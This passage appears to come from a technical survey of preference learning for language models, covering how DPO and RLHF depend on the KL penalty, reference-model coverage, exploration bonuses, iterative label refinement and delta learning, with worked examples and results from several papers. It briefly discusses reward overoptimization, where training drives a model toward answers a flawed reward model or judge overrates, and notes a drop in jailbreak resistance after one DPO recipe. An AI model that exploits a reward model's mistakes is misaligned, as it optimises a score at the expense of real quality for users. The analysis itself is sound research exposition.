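At $\beta = 0.5$, a perfectly trained model still names Zuma more than 99% of the time. DPO has the same optimum. If its data show a 73% preference for Ramaphosa, its loss is lowest when the odds of that answer have risen 7.4-fold, even though the model still ranks Zuma above Ramaphosa.

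How much preference optimization changes the relative probability of two responses depends on the reward gap between them divided by $\beta$. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for $\beta$. In that range, a gap of 1 is enough to overcome a low starting probability unless it is extremely low. But a gap of 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% preference, multiplies the preferred response's relative probability by only 7.4 at $\beta = 0.1$. A fault that people mind only slightly can therefore remain at a value of $\beta$ that would remove a more obvious one.

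As the bottom row of the table shows, and as Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, no finite reward can recover an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability. Language models hardly ever give an answer a probability of exactly zero, because their output layer assigns every token some probability. But the product of many small probabilities over a long answer can be so close to zero that it makes no practical difference.

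### Answers that nobody samples

The formula describes the optimal policy and assumes that the reward of every answer is known. In practice, labelers can only prefer an answer they have seen. If the Ramaphosa answer has probability 0.001, eight samples include it 0.8% of the time, and an even chance of seeing it at least once takes about 700 samples, far more than labelers compare for one prompt. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum would give the better answer 96% of the probability, but training might never move toward it because every comparison is between two versions of "Zuma".

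Lowering $\beta$ raises the optimum but doesn't add samples at the start. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, made this precise for online DPO, which repeatedly samples two answers from the current model, collects a preference, and refits the model to all the comparisons so far. They considered a single prompt with two possible answers and $\beta$ below about 0.087. For each such $\beta$ there is a reference model from which, with a probability that doesn't shrink as $\beta$ does, every model that online DPO produces in the first

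$$T \le \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$, 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion at $\beta = 0.005$. The numbers explode because a smaller $\beta$ makes it optimal to adopt ever rarer answers, and the proof chooses a reference model in which the best answer is very rare.

This is a worst case because it leaves out anything the model might learn from other prompts, and real preference datasets have thousands of them. A reward model that has learned to give correct names high scores elsewhere may score "Ramaphosa" highly without having seen it here, and training on related questions may make the answer less rare. But the result shows that sampling from the current model, which people often recommend to fix the weaknesses of offline data, isn't enough by itself.

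### Coverage

The theory summarizes both problems in one number, the coverage coefficient:

$$C = \max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the running example at $\beta = 0.1$, the coverage coefficient is 0.957 divided by 0.001, or about 957. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, interpret it as roughly the number of answers one must draw from the reference model to get one with a high reward. A low coefficient means good coverage. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the coefficient can't exceed $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$.

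#### Why offline DPO needs more of it

DPO and RLHF share an optimum, so one might expect them to need the same coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved otherwise. They distinguished two conditions:

- Global coverage: $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \le C_{\text{glo}}$ for every answer and every model $\pi$ whatsoever. It is enough that the reference gives every possible answer at least probability $1/C_{\text{glo}}$.
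- Local coverage: the same ratio is at most $C_{\varepsilon}$, but only for models whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$.

Offline DPO can fail arbitrarily badly without global coverage, whereas online RLHF needs only local coverage.

The difference arises because DPO computes its loss only on stored answers, while online RLHF computes the KL penalty on the model's own samples. Suppose there are three possible answers and the reference model produces only the first two, so all the stored comparisons involve those. Suppose also that the rewards DPO learns for both answers, which it stores as probability ratios, are too low by 0.01. At $\beta = 0.1$, this error multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which nobody evaluated. The true KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, but the DPO loss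 does not reflect this. Online RLHF would penalize the third answer as soon as the model produced it.

Song and colleagues turned this into bounds. Let $J$ be the value of the KL-penalized objective under the true reward, and $\epsilon$ the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \lesssim C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \lesssim C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

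where the first bound requires global coverage. The second assumes that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, which keeps the trained model within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon = 2R'/\beta$. Clipping or normalizing the scores, as developers commonly do, ensures this. Local coverage is not a mild condition, though. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio can be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is modest. Online sampling stops probability from leaking to untested answers, but it doesn't supply good answers that the reference lacks.

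Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on stored preference pairs and adds a KL penalty on new answers sampled from the model, which need no labels. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence from the reference model was 69 after DPO and 49 after HyPO, which suggests that the DPO loss on stored pairs does not by itself keep the model close to the reference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 44.4% for DPO and 50.5% for HyPO. PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO.

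#### Coverage that improves during training

The coverage coefficient $C$ describes the model at the start of training. If an early round of comparisons raises the probability of the Ramaphosa answer from one in a thousand to one in twenty, the next round will contain it far more often. Kim and colleagues analyzed this process for on-policy DPO, where each batch of comparisons uses answers from the latest model. In their simplified setting, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ from offline data takes a number of comparisons proportional to $C/\epsilon^2$. With on-policy batches, $C$ is multiplied only by a logarithm of $1/\epsilon$, because the model has to overcome poor coverage only in the early rounds.

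However, each batch must still contain roughly $C$ comparisons, or the improvement may never begin. That is feasible when $C = 957$ but probably not when $C$ is a million, at least with human labelers. Kim and colleagues therefore also propose drawing half of the answers from a fixed distribution chosen to be as informative as possible, which in theory removes the dependence on coverage. Their proof for this method assumes that one can compute such a distribution over all possible answers, which is a demanding assumption when the answers are free text.

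### Paying for exploration

If rare answers are the bottleneck, an obvious remedy is to look for them deliberately. Xie and colleagues did this with exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which adds one term to the online DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)$$

Here the DPO loss is a sum over the comparisons so far, $\tilde{y}_i$ is an answer sampled from the reference model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Minimizing the extra term makes the reference model's typical answers less likely, which frees probability for answers that model rarely gives. Comparisons then show which of these answers are good, and training reinforces those. Each comparison pairs an answer from the current model with one from the reference model.

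The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on coverage by the best possible sampling distribution, not by the reference model. With two possible answers, an even split between them has a coverage coefficient of at most 2, however lopsided the reference is. So in the example where online DPO fails, the number of comparisons XPO needs does not grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. However, XPO's extra term makes the loss non-convex, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can always minimize it efficiently, even for simple models.

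Results on real models are modest. After three rounds starting from an 8-billion-parameter SFT model, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2, compared with 24.9 without the bonus. Xie and colleagues caution that retraining with a different random seed can change such win rates by 3 to 4 points, more than either gain.

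Bonuses of this kind also have a theoretical problem. Earlier work derived them from a formula that gives the reward model extra credit for making the best achievable value of the KL-penalized objective high. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that under the usual KL penalty this extra credit has no effect on the resulting language model, because the best achievable value is itself subject to the penalty, which favors answers that the reference already gives. Earlier methods encouraged exploration only because their practical versions departed from the formula. The paper proposes bonuses that provably favor answers with low reference probability.

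On ordinary chat prompts, their bonuses raised the win rate against the starting model to one to three points above DPO's. They then tried mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts. The chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers was correct, averaged over three benchmarks, was 56.9% with DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with the bonuses. This larger gain is consistent with exploration mattering most where good answers are rare. However, a program checked the answers and every training pair contained a correct one, so the model could learn nothing from problems for which there was no correct answer to put in a pair.

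Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi distinguish the number of labels an algorithm needs from the amount of computation. An algorithm can use few labels without good coverage, as XPO does. But they proved that any algorithm that uses few labels and can reach answers only by sampling from the model must, in the worst case, draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient. In their proof, one good answer is hidden among a vast number of others. The algorithm can either search blindly through possible model parameters, which takes exponentially long, or keep sampling until the answer appears.

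Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many answers from the reference model and requests rewards only for pairs that differ in some way the labeled pairs don't yet cover. Finding a rare answer then takes mostly computing time and hardly any extra labeling. This is encouraging for the Zuma model, since drawing a thousand short answers takes little computation. However, the guarantee applies to a simplified class of models, roughly those in which training adjusts only the last layer.

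### The same preferences from different starting points

The closed-form solution predicts that identical preferences will produce different models if the references differ. Two experiments have tested versions of this.

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that developers often run preference learning on a reference model that has lost rare but desirable behaviors. In their case, the loss comes from distillation into a smaller model, which tends to keep common behaviors and drop unusual ones. They call the result a low-recall trap, in which the model seldom samples the lost behavior and the KL penalty discourages relearning it.

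The first test used a toy model whose answers were points on a plane, grouped into clusters, with the highest reward near one cluster. One reference model had six clusters and the other had three or four. Their average rewards were similar at the start, but the six-cluster model produced more than twice as many samples near the maximum as the three-cluster one. With PPO, GRPO or DPO, running preference learning before compressing the model gave higher rewards and less variation between runs than compressing it first. More training didn't close the gap. Running preference learning first also gave better results with small language models from the SmolLM2 family.

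The toy result fits the theory well. The language-model result is weaker evidence, because the better reference was also a larger model (360 million parameters compared with 135 million) and the target behavior was text to which another model assigned high probability, not rare text. Cha and Cho claim that DPO's updates vanish when the reference gives the preferred answer a low probability. This is false at the start of training, when both answers have an implicit reward of zero and the update has its usual size. The limit is how far the preferred answer's odds must rise. The KL penalty becomes infinite only as the reference probability approaches zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, raising a one-in-a-million answer to near certainty adds a penalty of about 1.4, which is more than a reward gap of 1 but less than a gap of 2. Because distillation caused the loss of rare behaviors, the experiments don't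 show how often SFT causes the same loss.

Yuan and colleagues varied the starting point more directly. They took questions from Reddit and Stack Exchange with several human-written answers that people had voted on, and ran DPO on pairs of those answers. Each run started either from an existing chat model or from the same model after SFT on the human answers. They used two chat models and two datasets, for a total of four settings. They then compared numerical representations of the texts to measure how far the model's own answers were from human answers to the same questions.

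After SFT on human answers, DPO moved the model's answers away from human ones in all four settings. From the unmodified chat model, it moved them closer in three out of four. The closed-form solution accounts for this. If the reference already answers as people do, any reward that prefers some answers to others must tilt it away from that distribution. To land exactly on the human distribution $p_H$ from some other reference, the reward would have to be

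$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{p_H(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the prompt. In other words, the reward must contain precisely the correction that this reference needs, and people who vote for the answer they like better aren't trying to supply one.

The experiment is informative about references, but changing the checkpoint changed both the reference and the parameters from which training started, so it can't show which of them mattered. The results also differ somewhat between measures, as DPO usually made unseen human answers less probable, even when training started from the unmodified chat model. Sounding less like a person is not necessarily a fault in an assistant, either. With faulty demonstrations, too, comparisons adjust whatever distribution they are applied to, and the same adjustment can improve one model and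 worsen another.

### Loosening the hold of the reference

Making $\beta$ very small weakens the limit in the closed-form solution. At InstructGPT's setting of 0.02, a reward gap of 1 would overcome odds of a million to one. But the same change that makes rare answers people prefer more likely also does so, equally, for rare answers the reward model overrates.

Suppose the Zuma example has a third answer, a piece of confident nonsense that the reference model produces once in a million samples. The reward model mistakenly scores it 1 higher than "Ramaphosa", which in turn scores 1 higher than "Zuma". At $\beta = 0.5$, the trained model still names Zuma more than 99% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the nonsense gets about 95% of the probability and Ramaphosa about 4%. Ramaphosa's probability peaks at only a third, near $\beta = 0.145$, so no choice of $\beta$ makes the model reliably correct.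 Raising the reward model's score at the expense of real quality is known as overoptimization. Training seldom samples a one-in-a-million answer, which gives some protection against such exploits but also makes the model unlikely to learn rare good answers.

Another option is to refresh the reference, replacing it with the current model after every round. If the reward stays the same, each round multiplies the odds again, and after $K$ rounds the model is

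$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(K\, r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

which is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $K$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the Ramaphosa answer would climb from 0.1% to 0.7%, 5%, 29%, 75% and 96% over five rounds, ending where a single round at $\beta = 0.1$ would have put it. The advantage of going step by step is that developers can collect new comparisons along the way, when the answer has become common enough to appear in them and before any exploit has taken over. Without new comparisons, refreshing only hides how weak the penalty has become. Kim and colleagues warn that the model eventually collapses onto the single highest-scoring answer, and they recommend keeping the original reference or subtracting from the reward what earlier rounds have already absorbed. Self-play fine-tuning avoids this in the ideal case, because its implied reward shrinks as the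 model approaches the demonstrations.

Removing the reference model has different effects in reinforcement learning and DPO. In reinforcement learning, it is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to zero, so the optimal policy gives the highest-scoring answer, and the SFT model matters only because it determines which answers are available for sampling. In DPO, the score becomes $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is equivalent to using a reference that gives all answers the same probability. With a 73% preference for "Ramaphosa" over "Zuma" and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy then makes "Ramaphosa" 7.4 times as probable as "Zuma", regardless of what the model learned from the demonstrations. That would correct the error, but it also removes the protection for correct behavior that the model learned from the demonstrations and the comparisons don't test, which may include safety behavior.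 It also introduces a length bias, because a long answer usually has a much lower total probability than a short one, and the reference no longer cancels out that difference.

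## Whether comparisons can repair poor demonstrations

In theory, preference learning can move a model far from a bad reference model if the penalty for moving away is weak enough and the comparisons are correct. But poor demonstrations are a reason to doubt the comparisons, because the same people may produce both, as InstructGPT's contractors did, and people who write poor demonstrations may also be poor judges.

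Experimental results seem to conflict on how much comparisons can repair poor demonstrations. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) deliberately made both the demonstrations and the comparisons unreliable, and found that DPO added almost nothing to SFT. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) improved good models by running DPO on pairs of answers that were mostly worse than the models' own. These results are compatible if the benefit of DPO depends mainly on whether the rankings are right and how much the starting model has to unlearn.

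### Flawed demonstrations and a flawed judge

Researchers studying unreliable supervision need tasks that the supervisor often gets wrong but the researchers can still grade. Ye and colleagues used grade-school math problems (GSM8K), SQL database queries (BIRD), and a mix of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that a model should refuse (SaferPaca). A program checked the math answers and ran the SQL code, and GPT-4o compared the SaferPaca responses with reference answers.

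A small language model stood in for the fallible supervisor. The researchers fine-tuned it on correct demonstrations, then used its answers to new prompts, mistakes included, as demonstrations for a larger base model. The judge was a classifier built from the same small base model and trained to pick a correct demonstration over a worse answer from the small model partway through its fine-tuning. The experiments covered four settings: a 2-billion-parameter model supervising a 7-billion one on math, the same pair on instructions, a 2-billion model supervising a 70-billion one on SQL, and a 7-billion model supervising a 70-billion one on math.

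After SFT, the larger models outperformed their teachers in all four settings. This effect, known as weak-to-strong generalization, probably occurs because the larger base model already has much of the needed skill, which even flawed demonstrations can bring out. But the same base models did much better still when trained on correct demonstrations, and preference learning would have to close that gap.

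DPO hardly closed the gap. In each round, the current model wrote two answers to every prompt, the classifier picked one, and DPO trained the model on the resulting pairs. Over several rounds, accuracy rose slightly, stayed flat, or fell.

Two controls on the math task separate the effect of poor demonstrations from that of poor comparisons. The first kept the flawed SFT model but replaced the classifier with a perfect judge, which checked both answers against the known solution. DPO then improved the model. The second used the same judge with an SFT model trained only on the demonstrations with correct answers, and DPO was even more effective. So poor demonstrations made DPO less effective, but it stopped working only when the comparisons were poor too.

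### No good setting for the penalty

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a dilemma in setting $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. With a perfect judge, lower values consistently worked better, since the model had a lot to correct and a weak penalty let it change more. With the unreliable judge, low values left the model worse than it had been after SFT, and only a narrow range of fairly high values gave any gain. They interpret this as the model overoptimizing for the judge's mistakes. A strong enough penalty prevents this but also blocks the large changes that the flawed model needs.

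The closed-form solution reproduces this pattern in a simple example. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each prompt and gives the correct one 70% of the time. One judge picks the correct answer in 80% of comparisons on every prompt. Another does so on half of the prompts, but on the other half picks it only 40% of the time. Fully optimized, the model ends up giving the correct answer this often:

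| $\beta$ | Judge right 80% of the time on all prompts | Judge right 80% of the time on half, 40% on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 0.3 | almost 100% | 69% |
| 1 | 90% | 76% |
| 3 | 79% | 73% |

The penalty only hinders improvement with the first judge. With the second, a weak penalty turns a slight preference for wrong answers into near certainty, and even the best available setting gains only 6 points.

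The second judge is right 60% of the time overall. If its errors were random, with a 60% chance of being right on each prompt, the model would again reach almost 100% with a weak penalty and enough comparisons. Systematic errors are therefore much more harmful than random ones, and Ye and colleagues expect unreliable supervisors to make systematic ones, through faulty reasoning or social bias. Their judge probably shared blind spots with the demonstrator, because both came from the same small base model. If so, it would have tended to approve the mistakes that the larger model had picked up during SFT.

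### Repairing the data instead of the model

Iterative label refinement (ILR), the alternative that Ye and colleagues propose, uses comparisons to decide which demonstrations to replace. One round goes as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two equal halves.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts in the half that it didn't see.
4. Ask the judge to compare each existing demonstration with the new answer to the same prompt.
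5. Replace the demonstration where the judge prefers the new answer, up to a limit $\alpha$, set at 15% of the dataset per round. If more new answers win, use the ones about which the judge is most confident.
6. Fine-tune a new model, starting again from the base model, on the whole updated dataset.

Step 3 needs cross-labeling because a model tends to repeat a mistake from its training data when it gets the same prompt again. On prompts it hasn't seen, it often does better than its teacher (the weak-to-strong effect). In the simulations, the judge considered only new answers that differed in substance from the old ones, for example in the final number of a math solution.

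According to Ye and colleagues, the data improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. This is exact only if the new answers are about as good as the old ones. Let $u$ be the share of prompts for which the old answer is right and the new one wrong, $v$ the share for which it is the other way round, and $q$ the chance that the judge picks the right one. If there were no limit on replacements, a round would increase the number of correct demonstrations when

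$$q\,v > (1-q)\,u$$

If $u = v$, the judge must be right more than half the time. In the first round the new answers are usually better, so $v > u$ and a judge that is right slightly less than half the time would be enough. Later, once the demonstrations have improved, the new answers may no longer be better. If $u$ is twice $v$, the judge must be right more than two-thirds of the time.

ILR outperformed DPO in all four settings, and on math its advantage was clearer with the 70-billion-parameter model. The demonstrations became more accurate from round to round. With a perfect judge, they eventually matched or exceeded the accuracy of a model trained on correct demonstrations, but the gains were modest with the unreliable judge. For the smaller math models, both methods stayed between about 35% and 39% accuracy through six rounds.

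After one round, ILR's models had moved further from the original SFT model, in KL divergence, than the DPO models had, so ILR's success didn't come from staying close to the SFT model. ILR retrains from the base model, which discards what the previous model learned from demonstrations that have since been replaced. Retraining also limits the harm from the judge's errors. A wrong comparison in ILR puts one bad answer into the dataset, and the next model imitates it along with everything else, whereas in DPO a wrong comparison pushes the model in the wrong direction, and with a weak penalty the model can move much further in that direction than either answer in the pair.

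The judge is still necessary, even if unreliable. Performance declined when the researchers replaced a fraction of the demonstrations in each round without consulting a judge. The results with FLAME supported the same conclusion.

The confidence rule in step 5 may account for part of ILR's advantage, since it limits ILR to the judge's most confident choices, whereas standard DPO trains on all of them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* found that preference learning on only the comparisons about which a weak model was highly confident gave better results than using the full set of human annotations. A weak judge may therefore be more useful than its average accuracy suggests, if its most confident choices are also its most accurate.

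There may also be a limit to what refinement can achieve. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves under standard assumptions that label refinement leaves some error it can't remove, even though an ideal procedure, impractical to compute, would do better. It isn't clear how closely this result applies to ILR, which gets new information from the judge in every round.

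#### The test with people

Ye and colleagues then replaced the small models with people working under time pressure. Online workers wrote demonstrations for 1,000 instructions, with one to two minutes for each. In other tasks, workers chose between two answers in 30 to 60 seconds. The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons per method per round, for two rounds, and used them to train Llama 3 70B. With $\alpha = 0.1$, ILR could replace at most 100 demonstrations per round.

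One worker who was asked to explain what a random forest is wrote that it was a forest in nature that doesn't appear on maps. The model explained the machine learning method of that name, and its answer replaced the worker's in the dataset after a comparison of the two. In both rounds, workers chose the model's answer over the human one with at least moderate confidence more than 20% of the time. They chose fewer model answers in the second round, so replacing answers this way may have diminishing returns.

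ILR improved faster and more steadily than DPO, but DPO didn't fail as it had in the simulations. With a strong penalty it improved slowly, and with a weak one it improved quickly and then leveled off. The results most resembled the simulation with poor demonstrations and good comparisons, and Ye and colleagues infer that workers could judge these answers fairly easily even in a hurry. This favors the standard pipeline, which relies on judging being easier than writing. The study is therefore better evidence that ILR uses comparisons efficiently than that DPO breaks down with human judges. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because workers judged answers only from the DPO run with $\beta = 0.1$. Runs with other values of $\beta$ reused those judgments, so in the second round they trained on answers from a different model.

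Ye and colleagues name two main limitations. First, they tested DPO but not RLHF with a separate reward model and PPO, which might behave differently. Second, people in a hurry may make different mistakes from people facing a task beyond their ability, so the researchers suggest repeating the study with competition mathematics or harder programming. They also propose running ILR first and then DPO or PPO, once the demonstrations contain fewer errors for the model to learn.

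### Learning from a bad answer and a worse one

The delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues is that preference learning depends mainly on the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta. Under this hypothesis, when the preferred answer is no better than what the model can already produce, SFT on it would harm the model or at best leave it unchanged, but training the model to prefer it to a worse answer makes the model better than either answer.

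The first test used UltraFeedback, a public collection of ranked model answers, after removing every answer from a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The remaining answers were used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers paired with the rejected ones raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rose from 57.8 to 59.0 with DPO.

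Gains of about a point could have various causes, so another experiment measured quality by the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to define and control. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
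| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to another answer with 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model toward the numbers in the data, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between preferred and rejected answers. The result with 81 sections is also an extreme example of overoptimization, because the model had begun to make nearly every word a heading, which no training answer did. Coverage theory can't account for such a change because it treats each answer separately. The change happens because training a neural network on one pair also alters the probability of many answers it never saw in training. The same tendency may make a model exaggerate a judge's mistakes.

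#### Matching Tülu 3 without a strong teacher

Geng and colleagues next applied the idea to a complete training recipe, Tülu 3, whose preference data is built from strong models' answers, judged by GPT-4o at a cost of about $10,000. They kept the prompts and the SFT model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used no judge, taking every preferred answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The SFT model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. DPO raised the average to 63.0 with the original Tülu 3 data and to 63.4 with the Qwen pairs.

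The two models that started level, the SFT model and Qwen 2.5 3B, had very different strengths, which makes some of the gains more surprising than others:

| Benchmark | SFT model | Model that wrote the preferred answers | SFT model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 |
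| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 61.2 | 31.5 | 62.0 |
| Average of all eleven | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 |

The improvement in mathematics could have come from a teacher that was better at it. A better teacher can't explain the improvement in following instructions, or why the score on DROP didn't fall even though the teacher was far worse at it. Preferred answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which averages 45.8, still raised the SFT model to 59.3 when paired with answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter version.

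Later work has extended these results to models that reason at length. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using delta learning in the preference stage of a full open model, because further SFT on the preferred answers had stopped helping. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. SFT on answers from a weaker 7-billion-parameter model made it worse, but DPO improved it when those same answers were preferred over answers from a 3-billion-parameter model. It improved about as much as it did with DPO on correct and incorrect answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

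Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They took pairs of answers from a single model and varied which were correct. All four combinations raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But it's not obvious why a model's wrong answers should contain better reasoning than its right ones. Some of the gain may come from DPO on this kind of text, regardless of the ranking. In Geng's experiments, by contrast, reversing the preference usually did harm.

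#### Why the difference can be enough

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each model is a vector of $d$ numbers, and one vector, $\theta^*$, classifies everything correctly. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, $c$, to those of a worse one, $r$. On average, each update moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors, scaled to length 1. Since teacher $c$ is closer to $\theta^*$, that difference points partly toward $\theta^*$, even if both teachers are worse than the student. Training starts to help when

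$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

$\alpha$ measures how well a model aligns with $\theta^*$, where 1 is perfect alignment. The subscript 0 denotes the student. The vector $e$ is the part of a model's scaled vector perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and it represents the model's errors. The left side is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. The right side is positive when the student's errors resemble the preferred teacher's more than the rejected teacher's, in which case training reinforces the student's errors.

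With many dimensions, unrelated errors hardly overlap, so the right side is close to zero. For example, if the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, then with more than 2,000 dimensions at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs of such teachers will help. Language models are far more complicated, so this explains how delta learning could work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

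### Why DPO failed in one case and worked in the other

The starting models were quite different. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from large amounts of good data and had no planted faults, so DPO only had to extend what they did well. The models of Ye and colleagues had learned the task only from flawed demonstrations, so they had to change a lot to recover. That required a weak penalty, and therefore reliable comparisons.

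The experiments also differed in how they ranked answers. In the delta learning experiments, the two answers usually came from models of different ability, which created a gap in quality. Ranking by model size agreed with GPT-4o's judgment 80.5% of the time. In the experiments on unreliable supervision, both answers came from the same model, so the gap would tend to be smaller, and a weak classifier had to judge which answer was better.

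The theorem suggests a further reason, because it relies on the teachers' errors being largely unrelated to the student's. A model that has imitated a flawed supervisor has that supervisor's errors, and a judge with the same errors will tend to prefer answers that contain them. The right side of the inequality may then be too large for training to help. This extends a result about simple classifiers well beyond what anyone has proved, but it fits the controls, in which DPO did improve the flawed model when a perfect judge ranked the model's own answers. Both lines of work show that DPO can learn from mediocre answers if the rankings are right.

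The failures of delta learning also show that it isn't always enough for comparisons to be right on average. Qwen 2.5 3B is better than the 1.5-billion-parameter version at most things but easier to jailbreak (trick into complying with harmful requests). After DPO on their answers, the Tülu model's average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after DPO on the original data. Geng and colleagues suspect that, for this behavior, the training favored the worse of the two models. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a similar failure. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's answers over a 3-billion-parameter one's lowered its score on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark, by 1.3 points.

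Neither main study trained a model on flawed demonstrations and then on preference pairs of weak and weaker answers from unrelated models, an experiment that would connect the two studies. If the shared-error explanation is right, such pairs should work better than the original supervisor's judgments.

### How good the preferred answers have to be

Geng and colleagues tested whether developers need to pay for good answers, or whether a difference in quality between preferred and rejected answers is enough. They used all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The quality of the preferred answers also mattered, but not much once it passed roughly the level of the model being trained.

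The model got worse when it was trained to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter model over those from either the 32-billion or the 14-billion one. During training, the probability of both answers fell. DPO allows this because its loss depends on the gap between the two scores, not their level. When both answers are far better than the model's own, lowering the probability of both may mean unlearning good behavior.

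In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with the same SFT model but reached a different conclusion. They used a reward model to sort answers to about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts into five levels of quality, then varied the quality of either the chosen or the rejected answer while holding the other fixed. Before DPO, the SFT model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2.

| Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 score after DPO, as the varied answer gets better |
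|---|---|
| Worst answer rejected, preferred answer varied | 25.8, 26.7, 30.9, 36.5 |
| Best answer preferred, rejected answer varied | 36.5, 34.5, 34.2, 33.6 |

Improving the preferred answer raised scores by over 10 points, while improving the rejected one lowered them by about 3. A better preferred answer also widens the quality gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues measured the effects of the preferred answer's quality and the gap separately. Better preferred answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held nearly constant, and a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred answers were held constant.

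The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Training on pairs in which the second-worst answer was preferred to the worst still doubled the SFT model's score, as delta learning would predict. Answer quality had large effects on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers, but on grade-school math the score after DPO ranged only from 78.6% to 80.8% across all these UltraFeedback pairings. Geng's averages cover eleven benchmarks, mostly of knowledge or reasoning, so they would largely hide an effect on chat style.

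Pan and colleagues go further and argue that one shouldn't expect DPO to produce answers much better than the preferred ones. Their own formula doesn't support this in general. If the preferred and rejected answers come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, they show that the DPO optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

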